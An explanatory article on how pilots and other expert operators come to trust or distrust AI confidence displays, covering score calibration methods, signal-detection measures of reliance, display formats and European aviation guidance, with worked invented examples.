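# How Expert Operators Learn to Trust or Distrust AI Confidence Displays

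## Confidence displays and what it means to trust them correctly

A confidence display is a number, word, colour or graph that shows an operator how likely a system's recommendation is to be right. It is part of a decision-support system, software that weighs data and offers information, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. That person is often an expert operator, a trained professional such as a pilot or air traffic controller who is responsible for the decision. Hospitals, armed forces, factories and airlines use decision-support systems. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, classes AI that assists a human as Level 1, AI that cooperates with one as Level 2 and "advanced automation" as Level 3, so a system that only advises is at the low end of the scale.

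When a technical fault, a medical emergency or bad weather keeps a flight from reaching its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport to divert to. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a prototype aid for this decision and tried it with 32 professional pilots. Its screen lists the surrounding airports with runway data, weather, flying time, fuel remaining on arrival and NOTAMs (notices of abnormal conditions, such as a closed runway), and one version recommends up to three of them. If an aid of this kind put a single airport at the top and marked it 85%, should the crew go there?

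### What the 85% means

A confidence mark of 85% on a recommended airport means that about 85 out of every hundred recommendations with that mark should turn out right. It doesn't mean that the airport meets 85% of the crew's requirements, or that the landing has an 85% chance of going well. Somebody also has to define "right" beforehand, which is easy for a rain forecast but much harder for a choice between two airports, because the aircraft lands at only one of them.

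The manufacturer could instead publish the aid's overall reliability, the share of all its recommendations that are right. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show how likely this particular recommendation is to be right. For example, in an experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a simulated aid advised students on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and it was right on 75 missions in every block of 100. The 67 students who saw a confidence display had learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. In each block, the aid was "highly confident" in 50 recommendations, of which 45 were right, and "somewhat confident" in the other 50, of which 30 were right.

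An operator who knows only that a system is right 75% of the time has equal reason to follow every recommendation. With two confidence bands (categories or ranges on the display whose cases can be counted together), the operator knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong in the upper band and four in ten in the lower. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) argue in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that a high accuracy figure makes people readier to accept a system's output but may not help them tell which cases to trust.

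### Two calibrations

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field, and they are easy to run together.

Score calibration is the match between stated confidence and results, so a well-calibrated system's predictions at 85% confidence come true 85% of the time. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts rain with 90% probability on a set of days, of which only 70% turn out wet. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident in this way, and engineers have several ways to measure the gap and to shrink it.

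Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. The usual definition of trust, from Lee and See's influential 2004 review *Trust in automation*, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also argue that trust should be sensitive to differences in capability. Trust has poor "resolution" if it barely changes between a weak system and a strong one, and low "temporal specificity" if it follows the system's long-run record but not changes from one situation to the next. A confidence display is meant to help operators adjust their trust to each situation.

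A confidence score can be well calibrated when an operator's trust in it is not, and vice versa. Suppose the diversion aid's score is well calibrated, so that 85% of the recommendations marked 85% are right. A captain who relies on those recommendations and checks the ones marked 60% more closely has well-calibrated trust. Another captain, who ignores the display because of a bad experience with an earlier system, has poorly calibrated trust. Now suppose the aid is overconfident, so that only 65% of the recommendations marked 85% are right. A captain who has used it long enough to read "85%" as "right about two times in three" has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated score. A newcomer who takes the number at face value, as the first captain rightly did, trusts the aid too much.

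Improving the calibration of a confidence score does not automatically improve the calibration of users' trust in it. Nizri and colleagues showed rain forecasts to 150 online workers and loan predictions to another 175, with several versions of the score. Correcting the rain model cut the average gap between its stated confidence and the results from about nine percentage points to under one. The workers' reported trust did not differ significantly between the raw and corrected scores, and their decisions followed both about equally closely. But each worker saw only 20 cases, over which a nine-point gap amounts to about two outcomes, so few workers probably noticed it.

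A questionnaire alone can't show whether trust is well calibrated. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research still records trust as one overall rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. A pilot who rates an aid six out of seven may trust it too much or too little, depending on how often the aid is right. Asking people whether their trust is about right doesn't solve this. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea that question and cautions that the answers measure perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration.

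### From trust to reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Trust is an attitude that "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, as Lee and See put it. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to consult it, or find that consulting it isn't worth the trouble. *Understanding Is Key*, a 2018 analysis of trust in a working automation system, reports that operators who have more confidence in themselves than in the automation tend to do the job by hand. It also cites experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people turned to unreliable automation once faults had made the plant too much to manage manually.

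In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had participants identify colours with the help of an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The participants' dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their trust did not differ between the groups at any stage. A trust rating is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what operators did.

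Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Older papers call these misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of each from outside the laboratory. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

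### Scoring an operator's decisions

Every recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and describe one operator who has seen 100 recommendations from an aid that is right 75% of the time overall.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right (75)** | 60 (hits) | 15 (underreliance) |
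| **Advice wrong (25)** | 10 (overreliance) | 15 (correct rejections) |

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, here 60 of 75, or 80%. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, here the remaining 40%.

This operator made the correct decision 75 times. So did a second operator, who accepted 72 of the 75 right recommendations and 22 of the 25 wrong ones, and so would anyone who accepted everything without looking. Because all three have the same total, researchers use signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell two things apart separately from how inclined they are to give one of the answers.

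Imagine that each recommendation leaves the operator with an impression of how sound it is. Impressions vary, but right advice looks better on average. Assume that the impressions of right and of wrong advice each form a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, d′. The operator accepts whatever lies above some threshold, and the response bias, c, is the position of that threshold measured from the midpoint between the averages. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F are

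H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

Write z for the inverse of Φ, so that z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the operator in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is about 1.1 and c is about −0.3. For the second operator, z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(0.88) is 1.17, so d′ is about 0.6 and c is about −1.5. A negative c means the operator tends to agree, whatever the advice. The second operator is much worse at spotting bad recommendations and gets the same total by agreeing with nearly everything.

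A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, which happens often when there are few errors to catch. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the common correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total. The paper counts catching an error as a hit, so under its formula reluctance to challenge the system gives a positive c. Values of c from different studies should be compared only after checking what each study counts as a hit.

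Some bias towards accepting advice helps when the system is more accurate than the person, and some bias towards rejecting it helps when the person is more accurate. The right bias also depends on the stakes. The operator in the table could raise the total from 75 to about 79, at the same sensitivity, by moving c to about −1, but would then accept two thirds of the wrong advice. That's a good trade when sorting book reviews but may be a terrible one when choosing runways.

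Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating AI oversight as a detection task of this kind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the idea to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, some by doctors and most by lay people. When advice contradicted their first judgement, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was correct, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means weak discrimination and a leaning towards rejection. The students of Tatasciore and colleagues leaned towards acceptance, with a c of about −0.3. The two studies used different tasks and also scored different cases. Berger and colleagues scored only the cases in which the person already disagreed with the system, whereas Tatasciore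 and colleagues scored all of them, including easy agreements.

### Expert operators are not typical participants

Zhang, Feger and colleagues observe that most experiments on AI advice give simple, artificial tasks to lay people. It is unclear how far such results carry over to a cockpit.

A pilot who can choose a diversion airport unaided can compare that choice with the AI's recommendation. This skill should help, but the evidence is not very reassuring. Berger and colleagues found that people who did better unaided also did better with advice, but they saw no systematic difference in how high and low performers responded to it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave word puzzles to 290 online participants and found that recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before saying that a theme was present, with no significant change in accuracy.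 Participants who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing when a theme was present from when it was absent, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they required. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their experts were lay people who knew more about the puzzles, so the conclusion still needs to be tested with professionals.

Pilots can also draw on weather reports, NOTAMs, the state of the aircraft, and context that the aid may not take into account. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment on guessing people's incomes, participants had at most one fact about each person that the model lacked. Participants in experiments can also be short of time (Tatasciore's students had 25 seconds per mission), but an airline crew has to keep flying the aircraft while it decides. Many airlines train their pilots to work through such decisions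 in a fixed order, FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, then a deliberate pause, then decision, execution and check. A recommendation with a confidence score either comes at the end of this sequence or interrupts it.

The income-guessing participants also had less responsibility than a captain, who is accountable for the passengers. They gained five cents for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one.

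Experts are not sceptics by default. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Results from volunteers could overstate or understate experts' trust, so studies of trained crews, such as McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment with instructor pilots, carry more weight.

For operators like these, the usefulness of a confidence display depends on three questions. The first is what initially leads an expert to believe the scale. The second is how many recommendations an expert needs to see, together with their outcomes, before that belief is based on evidence, given that diversions are rare. The third is how an airline can assess, over months and years, whether the display agrees with experienced judgement, when nobody finds out what would have happened at the other airport.

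## How a confidence score is produced, tested and displayed

A confidence score, such as the 85% beside a recommended airport, usually starts as a raw score called a logit, which can be any real number. A neural network that chooses between options computes a logit for each one. The softmax function then turns the logits into percentages by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a diversion aid computes logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three airports, softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

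Those figures add up to 100% and look like probabilities, but nobody has yet compared them with results. The top figure is often too high because training keeps raising the percentage on the correct option even after the network picks that option. These high percentages carry over to new cases, where the network is wrong more often.

### Correcting the raw number

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Engineers divide every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. If sᵢ is the logit for option i, the adjusted probability is

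pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T).

They choose the value of T that makes the actual outcomes most probable in a set of past cases not used in training. A T of 1 changes nothing, a higher T brings the percentages closer together, and a lower T spreads them apart. With T = 1.5, the percentages for the three airports become 83.0%, 11.2% and 5.8%. Their order is the same, so the aid recommends the same airport and is right just as often, but the confidence shown beside the recommendation changes.

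A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), lists two alternatives. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to past results and can shift scores as well as stretch them. Histogram binning groups past cases by raw score and replaces each group's score with the share of its cases that turned out right. It can correct almost any pattern of errors, but only if every group has enough past cases. All of these corrections become outdated if the aid's accuracy changes, for example because the airline opens routes to a region with different weather.

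### Ensembles and prediction sets

A single network's percentages depend partly on chance in training. To see how much, engineers can build a deep ensemble by training several networks on the same task from different random starting points and averaging their outputs. Five networks average 70% for an airport if they all give it 70%, or if three give it 90% and two give it 40%. The wide spread in the second case suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer.

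*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) explains the usual division of uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation in what is being modelled, such as a gusting crosswind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as an airport that hardly appears in its training data. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The turbine study cites work from 2017 in which deep ensembles generally gave higher uncertainty on inputs unlike their training data. This can fail because an ensemble's networks, having learned from the same data, can all make the same mistake.

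Instead of one airport with a score, an aid that uses a prediction set shows the crew a list that contains the right airport at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. This rate is the set's coverage. Engineers usually build the set by conformal prediction. They take, for example, 99 past cases not used in training and note how far the network's percentage for the correct airport fell short of 100% in each. They sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest and take the 90th. (With n cases and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) If the 90th shortfall is 85 points, the list for a new flight includes every airport to which the network gives at least 15%. A flight with percentages of 83, 11 and 6 gets a list of one, and a flight with 45, 35 and 20 gets all three.

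The guarantee assumes that the new flight comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones. The new flight's shortfall is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds even if the network is poor, because a poor network produces long lists. But the 90% is an average over flights, so coverage could be 97% on routine diversions and far lower on rare ones. If the mix of flights changes, the guarantee no longer holds.

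*AviationLMM* (2026), a proposal for a large AI model for civil aviation, suggests a related technique, conformal alignment, to control false discoveries. It also recommends "reject options", which pass a case to a person when the system is too uncertain. A crew with a failing engine may prefer being handed the decision to being given a list of nine airports.

### Testing the score against results

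Engineers test a confidence score, however it was produced, by counting how often the advisories in each confidence band were correct. The invented log below covers 200 advisories, 50 in each of four bands.

| Confidence shown | Correct, out of 50 | Share correct | Shown minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 | 64% | −4 points |
| 70% | 34 | 68% | +2 points |
| 80% | 39 | 78% | +2 points |
| 95% | 41 | 82% | +13 points |

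A reliability diagram plots such a log with the displayed confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. If the score is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here the 60% band is slightly above the diagonal, the 70% and 80% bands are slightly below it, and the 95% band is well below it.

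Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and results, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in band b, N is the total, acc_b is the share correct and conf_b is the average confidence shown. For this log it is (4 + 2 + 2 + 13) / 4, or about 5 points.

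An ECE of five points overstates the problem in three of the bands and badly understates it in the top band, where a display of 95% implies two or three errors in 50 advisories and there were nine. Operators also check these advisories least. With 50 cases in each band, the smaller gaps could easily be chance, but the 13-point gap in the top band is very unlikely to be. Maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any band, would have revealed the problem, and so would a table with a row for each band. An airline that receives only an ECE from a manufacturer should ask for the table.

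Another weakness of ECE is that a system can score a perfect zero by always showing its overall accuracy, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. In the log, 146 of 200 advisories were correct, so a display that always showed 73% would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help operators pick out the bad advisories.

The Brier score partly deals with this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

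Brier = (1/N) Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²,

where pⱼ is the confidence shown for case j and yⱼ is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A correct advisory at 95% adds only 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident errors are expensive. The Brier score of the log is 0.197. The display stuck at 73% also scores 0.197. In other words, the overconfidence of the top band cancels nearly everything that the log gains by sorting advisories into bands. Showing 82% in that band, and changing nothing else, would bring the score down to 0.192.

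That is still only slightly better than the stuck display, because the bands don't separate good advice from bad very well. Engineers measure this separation with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score, 1 for a perfect one, and 0.60 for the scores in the log.

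Temperature scaling would be the wrong correction here. If each advisory is treated as a two-way choice between right and wrong, a temperature of about 1.9 lowers 95% to 82%. But it also lowers the 80% band to 67%, although 78% of the advisories in that band were correct. Histogram binning would show 64%, 68%, 78% and 82%, and engineers would then need new cases to test whether those figures hold.

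### How well current models are calibrated

Language models can state a confidence in words or figures when a user asks for one, so testers don't need access to the logits. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected such figures from 15 leading models and computed Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline was 0.1875, the score for guessing among four answers and always stating 25%. Two models did much better than the baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than stating 50% every time (0.25). Several models with reasonable accuracy also did worse than the baseline, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. An airline therefore can't assume that the aid with the best recommendations also has the most dependable percentages.

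*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of a model's next-word probabilities often separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the percentage it states. Engineers can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, a method called self-consistency.

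In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence on much harder material, open conjectures in geometric analysis. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 problems that it gave at least an even chance of being proved or disproved, and stated a probability of success for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. The AUROC was 0.714, so in about 71% of pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher stated probability. That's a useful signal, particularly since the selection rule had already excluded problems with low scores. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A display that ranks cases this well could therefore still show probabilities that are far too high.

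It is unclear whether such models will be used in cockpits. *AviationLMM* proposes one for the whole industry, while *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) interprets the EU's AI Act as excluding language models from safety-critical systems for now. Either way, these results don't transfer to a diversion aid, so its makers would have to repeat the tests on diversion decisions.

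### What a calibrated score leaves out

Even when the tests show a well-calibrated score, the crew of a particular flight still lacks some of what it needs.

The score may not reflect how closely the flight resembles the training data, and a calibration test can miss this because it averages over the cases in the test log. For example, an aid could show 85% for all airports and pass the test while being right 90% of the time at well-known airports and 50% of the time at remote ones, if seven flights in eight go to the well-known ones. A separate check can help. The gas turbine study combines a confidence estimate with a measure of how far each new input lies from the training data. Seeing "85%, but few similar cases" gives a crew a reason to look further that "85%" alone doesn't.

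A single percentage also doesn't show how close the runner-up is. If the top airport has 55%, the second could have 43%, or nine others could have 5% each. Even the full list of percentages gives only the chance that each airport is the best choice, not how much worse a wrong choice would be. Two airports with 55% and 43% might have nearly identical runways and weather, so choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference. But the second airport might instead have a runway that is too short if the rain gets heavier.

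A confidence score also leaves out how serious an error would be. A 5% chance that the aircraft can't stop on an icy runway deserves far more attention than a 20% chance that the passengers wait an hour for buses. A crew could sensibly accept the recommendation marked 80% and spend its time checking the one marked 95%, but a display that turns green above 90% would encourage the crew to do the opposite.

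### Percentages, words, colours and trends

Designers can display the same confidence score in several ways, and the choice affects what an operator can infer from it and what anyone can check afterwards.

| Format | What the operator can infer | What a log can check |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage ("85%") | The expected error rate, and small differences between recommendations | Stated confidence against results, after grouping nearby values |
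| Verbal category ("highly confident") | An order, and an error rate only if training defines the words | Results in each category, against the definition |
| Colour band (green, amber) | Whether the score is above a threshold, but not how far above | Results in each colour, against the threshold |
| Trend over time | Whether confidence is rising or falling, and when it changed | Results against the score at one agreed moment, and changes against known events |

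A percentage contains the most information and is the most exact, but it can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. No airline will collect enough diversions marked 87% to tell whether they prove correct more often than those marked 85%, so anyone checking the display has to group nearby scores.

Verbal confidence labels need a numerical definition. The students in the study by Tatasciore and colleagues could treat "highly confident" as 90% because they were taught that definition in training. Without it, one captain may read the label as 80% and another as 99%, and nobody can tell from a log that either is mistaken.

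Colour is quick to read, but cockpits already use red for warnings and amber for cautions, so a pilot could mistake an amber score for a fault. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a prototype that directs a startled pilot's attention to the right instruments. Pilots liked its colour coding but found red too strong.

Coarse bands can also hide, or arguably remove, a calibration problem. If the display in the invented log had shown green for scores of 80% and above and amber for the rest, 80 of 100 green advisories and 66 of 100 amber ones would have been correct. If the manual says that green advice is right about four times in five and amber advice about two times in three, the display is well calibrated, and the 13-point error disappears because the display no longer claims 95%. The operator loses little, since the 80% and 95% bands performed almost alike.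 If the 95% band had really been right 95% of the time, merging the two would have lost useful information.

A trend display shows how the score has changed, which the other formats do not. A score of 85% that was 97% ten minutes ago calls for a different response from one that has climbed from 60%. The timing of a change can also help the crew explain it. A drop just after a new weather report makes sense, but a drop with no apparent cause is a reason to check the inputs. Trends are harder to test because all the readings from one flight share a single outcome. Thirty readings therefore count as one case, and the log must record which one to use, preferably the one on the screen when the crew decided.

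### What aviation guidance asks designers to show

The main European text is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It sets objectives for companies seeking approval, although EASA calls them a first set and not definitive guidance. EASA lists diversion aids as an example of Level 1B, "human assistance", where the crew needs explanations to use the system's output. EASA considers the existing design rules sufficient for Level 1A, which includes enhanced traffic displays.

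EASA asks for a system that can indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty. The system should also monitor whether that confidence stays within a specified level, and whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which its performance is assured. This input check partly makes up for the limits of a calibrated score, since it can reveal that a flight is outside familiar conditions. EASA also wants the system to record the monitoring results, pilots to learn procedures for handling them, and crews to be told of unsafe operating conditions in time to act.

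EASA is less definite about whether the crew should see the confidence figure. It asks for explanations to include the figure "as needed" and to be short when time is short. These objectives prescribe no number, word or colour, and set no maximum gap between stated confidence and results. An aid that performed like the top band of the invented log would still deliver an indication of confidence, and only the manufacturer's own performance limits would rule it out.

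EASA is turning this guidance into formal rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, describes the proposed requirements as technology-neutral and covering transparency and human oversight. EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) described transparency as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A confidence score without a stated error rate would not meet that description well.

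*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, lists 165 requirements as questions for design teams. One question is whether uncertainty estimates accompany the system's information or decision "upon request". Others are whether the user can see the trade-offs the AI is making and the data it ignored, whether enough displays bypass the AI for the user to verify the true state of the system, and whether the user has seen examples of wrong AI advice in simulator training.

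Design teams applied these questions to three prototypes, including a diversion aid that 12 pilots used in simulations. The aid shows three airports as icons. A further layer explains which factors took priority, and the crew can change those priorities. Showing the alternatives helps with the runner-up problem, but the three airports are a prediction set only if the designers have measured how often the right one is among them.

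Showing uncertainty only on request keeps the screen uncluttered, which matters a lot in an emergency. However, a crew that finds the recommendation plausible may not ask for the estimate, and a low score would be more useful to that crew than to one that already has doubts and will ask.

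## How operators use the score in individual decisions

Aircraft icing is a demanding test for a decision aid. Ice can cause a stall by disturbing the airflow over the wings or the tailplane. Wing and tailplane stalls need nearly opposite recoveries. The pilot has little time to work out where the ice is, and misjudging it can make things worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the icing, and nine had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but inaccurate information left pilots worse off than those with no aid, especially when it came as a command. An icing aid is therefore safe only if pilots can tell when it is wrong.

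### Instructor pilots with an icing aid

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether a confidence display could help pilots judge when to trust a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator cockpit on a moving platform, using a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other fifteen saw a continually updated graph of its confidence.

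The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. A pilot who has seen low confidence has reason to treat the first response as a guess, whereas one who knows only that the aid is usually right may persist with a failing recovery.

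The graph also encouraged many pilots to follow a crude rule. They reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, according to Tatasciore and colleagues, who discuss the icing experiment in their own paper. The aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials and 25% of low-confidence ones, so following this rule meant rejecting correct advice on about one low-confidence trial in four.

Following high-confidence advice and rejecting the rest was still a good rule. If high- and low-confidence trials were equally common and rejecting the advice meant taking the only alternative, a pilot who used this rule would be right 82% of the time, compared with 57% for a pilot who followed all the advice. To do better, a pilot would need a way to identify the quarter of low-confidence advice that was correct, within a few seconds and while flying the aircraft.

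This is the strongest evidence for confidence displays, because the participants were experts and the outcome was whether the aircraft stalled. But each group had only 15 pilots, and few aids are wrong three times out of four when their confidence is low. A display that separates good advice from bad this sharply is much easier to use than one with bands at 90% and 60%.

### Students choosing vehicles

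Tatasciore and colleagues tested a display of the weaker kind in the vehicle-selection experiment described earlier. About half of the 131 students saw the confidence marks, and all 131 learned after each of 200 missions whether the aid had been right.

The marks made no overall difference. Students who saw them accepted 89% of the right advice and rejected 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students who didn't. Usability ratings, decision time, workload and trust did not differ significantly either. However, a comparison of the two bands shows that the students did not ignore the marks.

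| Students who saw the marks | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time to a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The "highly confident" mark made students readier to accept advice of both kinds, so they gained hits and let more errors through. The acceptance rates alone are enough to show that their bias moved and their sensitivity did not. In the lower band they accepted 87% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice, which gives

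d′ = z(0.87) − z(0.26) = 1.13 + 0.64 = 1.77

c = −½ (1.13 − 0.64) = −0.24.

In the upper band they accepted 91% and 36%, which gives

d′ = z(0.91) − z(0.36) = 1.34 + 0.36 = 1.70

c = −½ (1.34 − 0.36) = −0.49.

(The published values in the table differ slightly because they average the students' individual scores.) Sensitivity hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shift in bias was large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

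Moving the threshold was the right thing to do. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting advice cost the same, as they did in this task, the best threshold is

c = ln(share of advice wrong / share right) / d′,

which comes to −0.22 for the lower band and −1.22 for the upper. The students were almost exactly right in the lower band. In the upper band they moved only about a third of the way, and going all the way would have meant accepting nearly two thirds of the wrong advice. Even with perfect thresholds they would have made only one or two more correct decisions in every 100, so the display had very little to offer them.

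The icing pilots' habit would have reduced accuracy in this task. A student who rejected everything marked "somewhat confident" would have been right on 65 of 100 missions (45 in the upper band and 20 in the lower), compared with 75 for a student who always followed the aid.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trade-off when the reliability of the whole aid varied. The 193 participants, mostly students, used an aid that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. Those with the more reliable aid made more accurate decisions overall but were more inclined to accept its occasional bad advice.

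Sensitivity did rise in Tatasciore's experiment when students also saw how the aid had worked out its scores, which they did for half the missions. Their d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. The display included which hazards the aid had taken into account, so students could tell from a missing symbol on a graph that it had overlooked a storm. A confidence mark can warn an operator that a recommendation may be wrong, but the operator needs information about the case to find the error. The researchers expected the two to work together, with low confidence prompting a closer look at the calculations, but found no sign of this.

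### Why a display can work and still not help

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested confidence displays in an income-guessing experiment with 72 online workers. Each worker made a guess, saw information from an AI model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. When the model's confidence was shown, workers switched to its answer much more often if that confidence was above 80%. When it wasn't shown, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. By this measure the scores improved trust calibration, but they did not make the final answers more accurate.

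Whether a confidence display can raise accuracy depends on which cases the operator judges well unaided. For example, two captains might use an aid that is right 90% of the time in its upper confidence band and 60% in its lower band, with half the cases in each band. Both captains are right 80% of the time on their own.

| | Captain A | Captain B |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy, upper band | 80% | 95% |
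| Own accuracy, lower band | 80% | 65% |
| Own accuracy, all cases | 80% | 80% |
| Follows the aid every time | 75% | 75% |
| Follows the aid only in the upper band | 85% | 77.5% |

The display is equally well calibrated for both captains, but it helps only Captain A. The cases that are hard for the aid are no harder than the others for Captain A, who is right 85% of the time by following the aid in the upper confidence band and deciding alone in the lower one. That is five points better than without the aid. Captain B struggles with the same cases as the aid but is more accurate than it in both bands, so Captain B does best by ignoring it, even when its confidence is high.

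The benefit can be written as a formula. If the aid's accuracy in band b is a_b, the operator's is h_b, and their accuracies over all cases are a and h, the most that the display can add to a choice between the two is

V = Σ_b (n_b / N) × max(a_b, h_b) − max(a, h),

where n_b is the number of cases in the band and N is the total. For Captain A this is (90 + 80)/2 − 80, or 5 points. For Captain B it is (95 + 65)/2 − 80, or nothing.

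V is above zero only if the aid is more accurate than the operator in some bands and less accurate in others. If the aid is more accurate in every band, the operator should always follow it, and if it is less accurate in every band, the operator should never follow it. The confidence score doesn't change what the operator should do in either case.

This explains the income-guessing result. The workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was more accurate than the workers at every level of its confidence, so their best policy was to always accept its answer. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already, so their greater willingness to switch changed few answers. When its confidence was low, replacing its answers with their own would not have improved accuracy.

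The vehicle-selection students, by contrast, were already better than the aid on average. They were right about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions without it, and about 85% of the time with the aid and its marks, based on the published rates. They could have gained little by deferring to the aid in the upper band, where it was right 90% of the time, because they were already right in about 88% of those cases.

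Pilots were almost certainly more accurate than the icing aid when its confidence was low, and less accurate when its confidence was high. A pilot would do worse than the low-confidence advice only by being right on fewer than one trial in four, and better than the high-confidence advice only by being right on more than 89%. It was sensible for nearly any pilot between those extremes to reject the low-confidence advice and follow the high-confidence advice.

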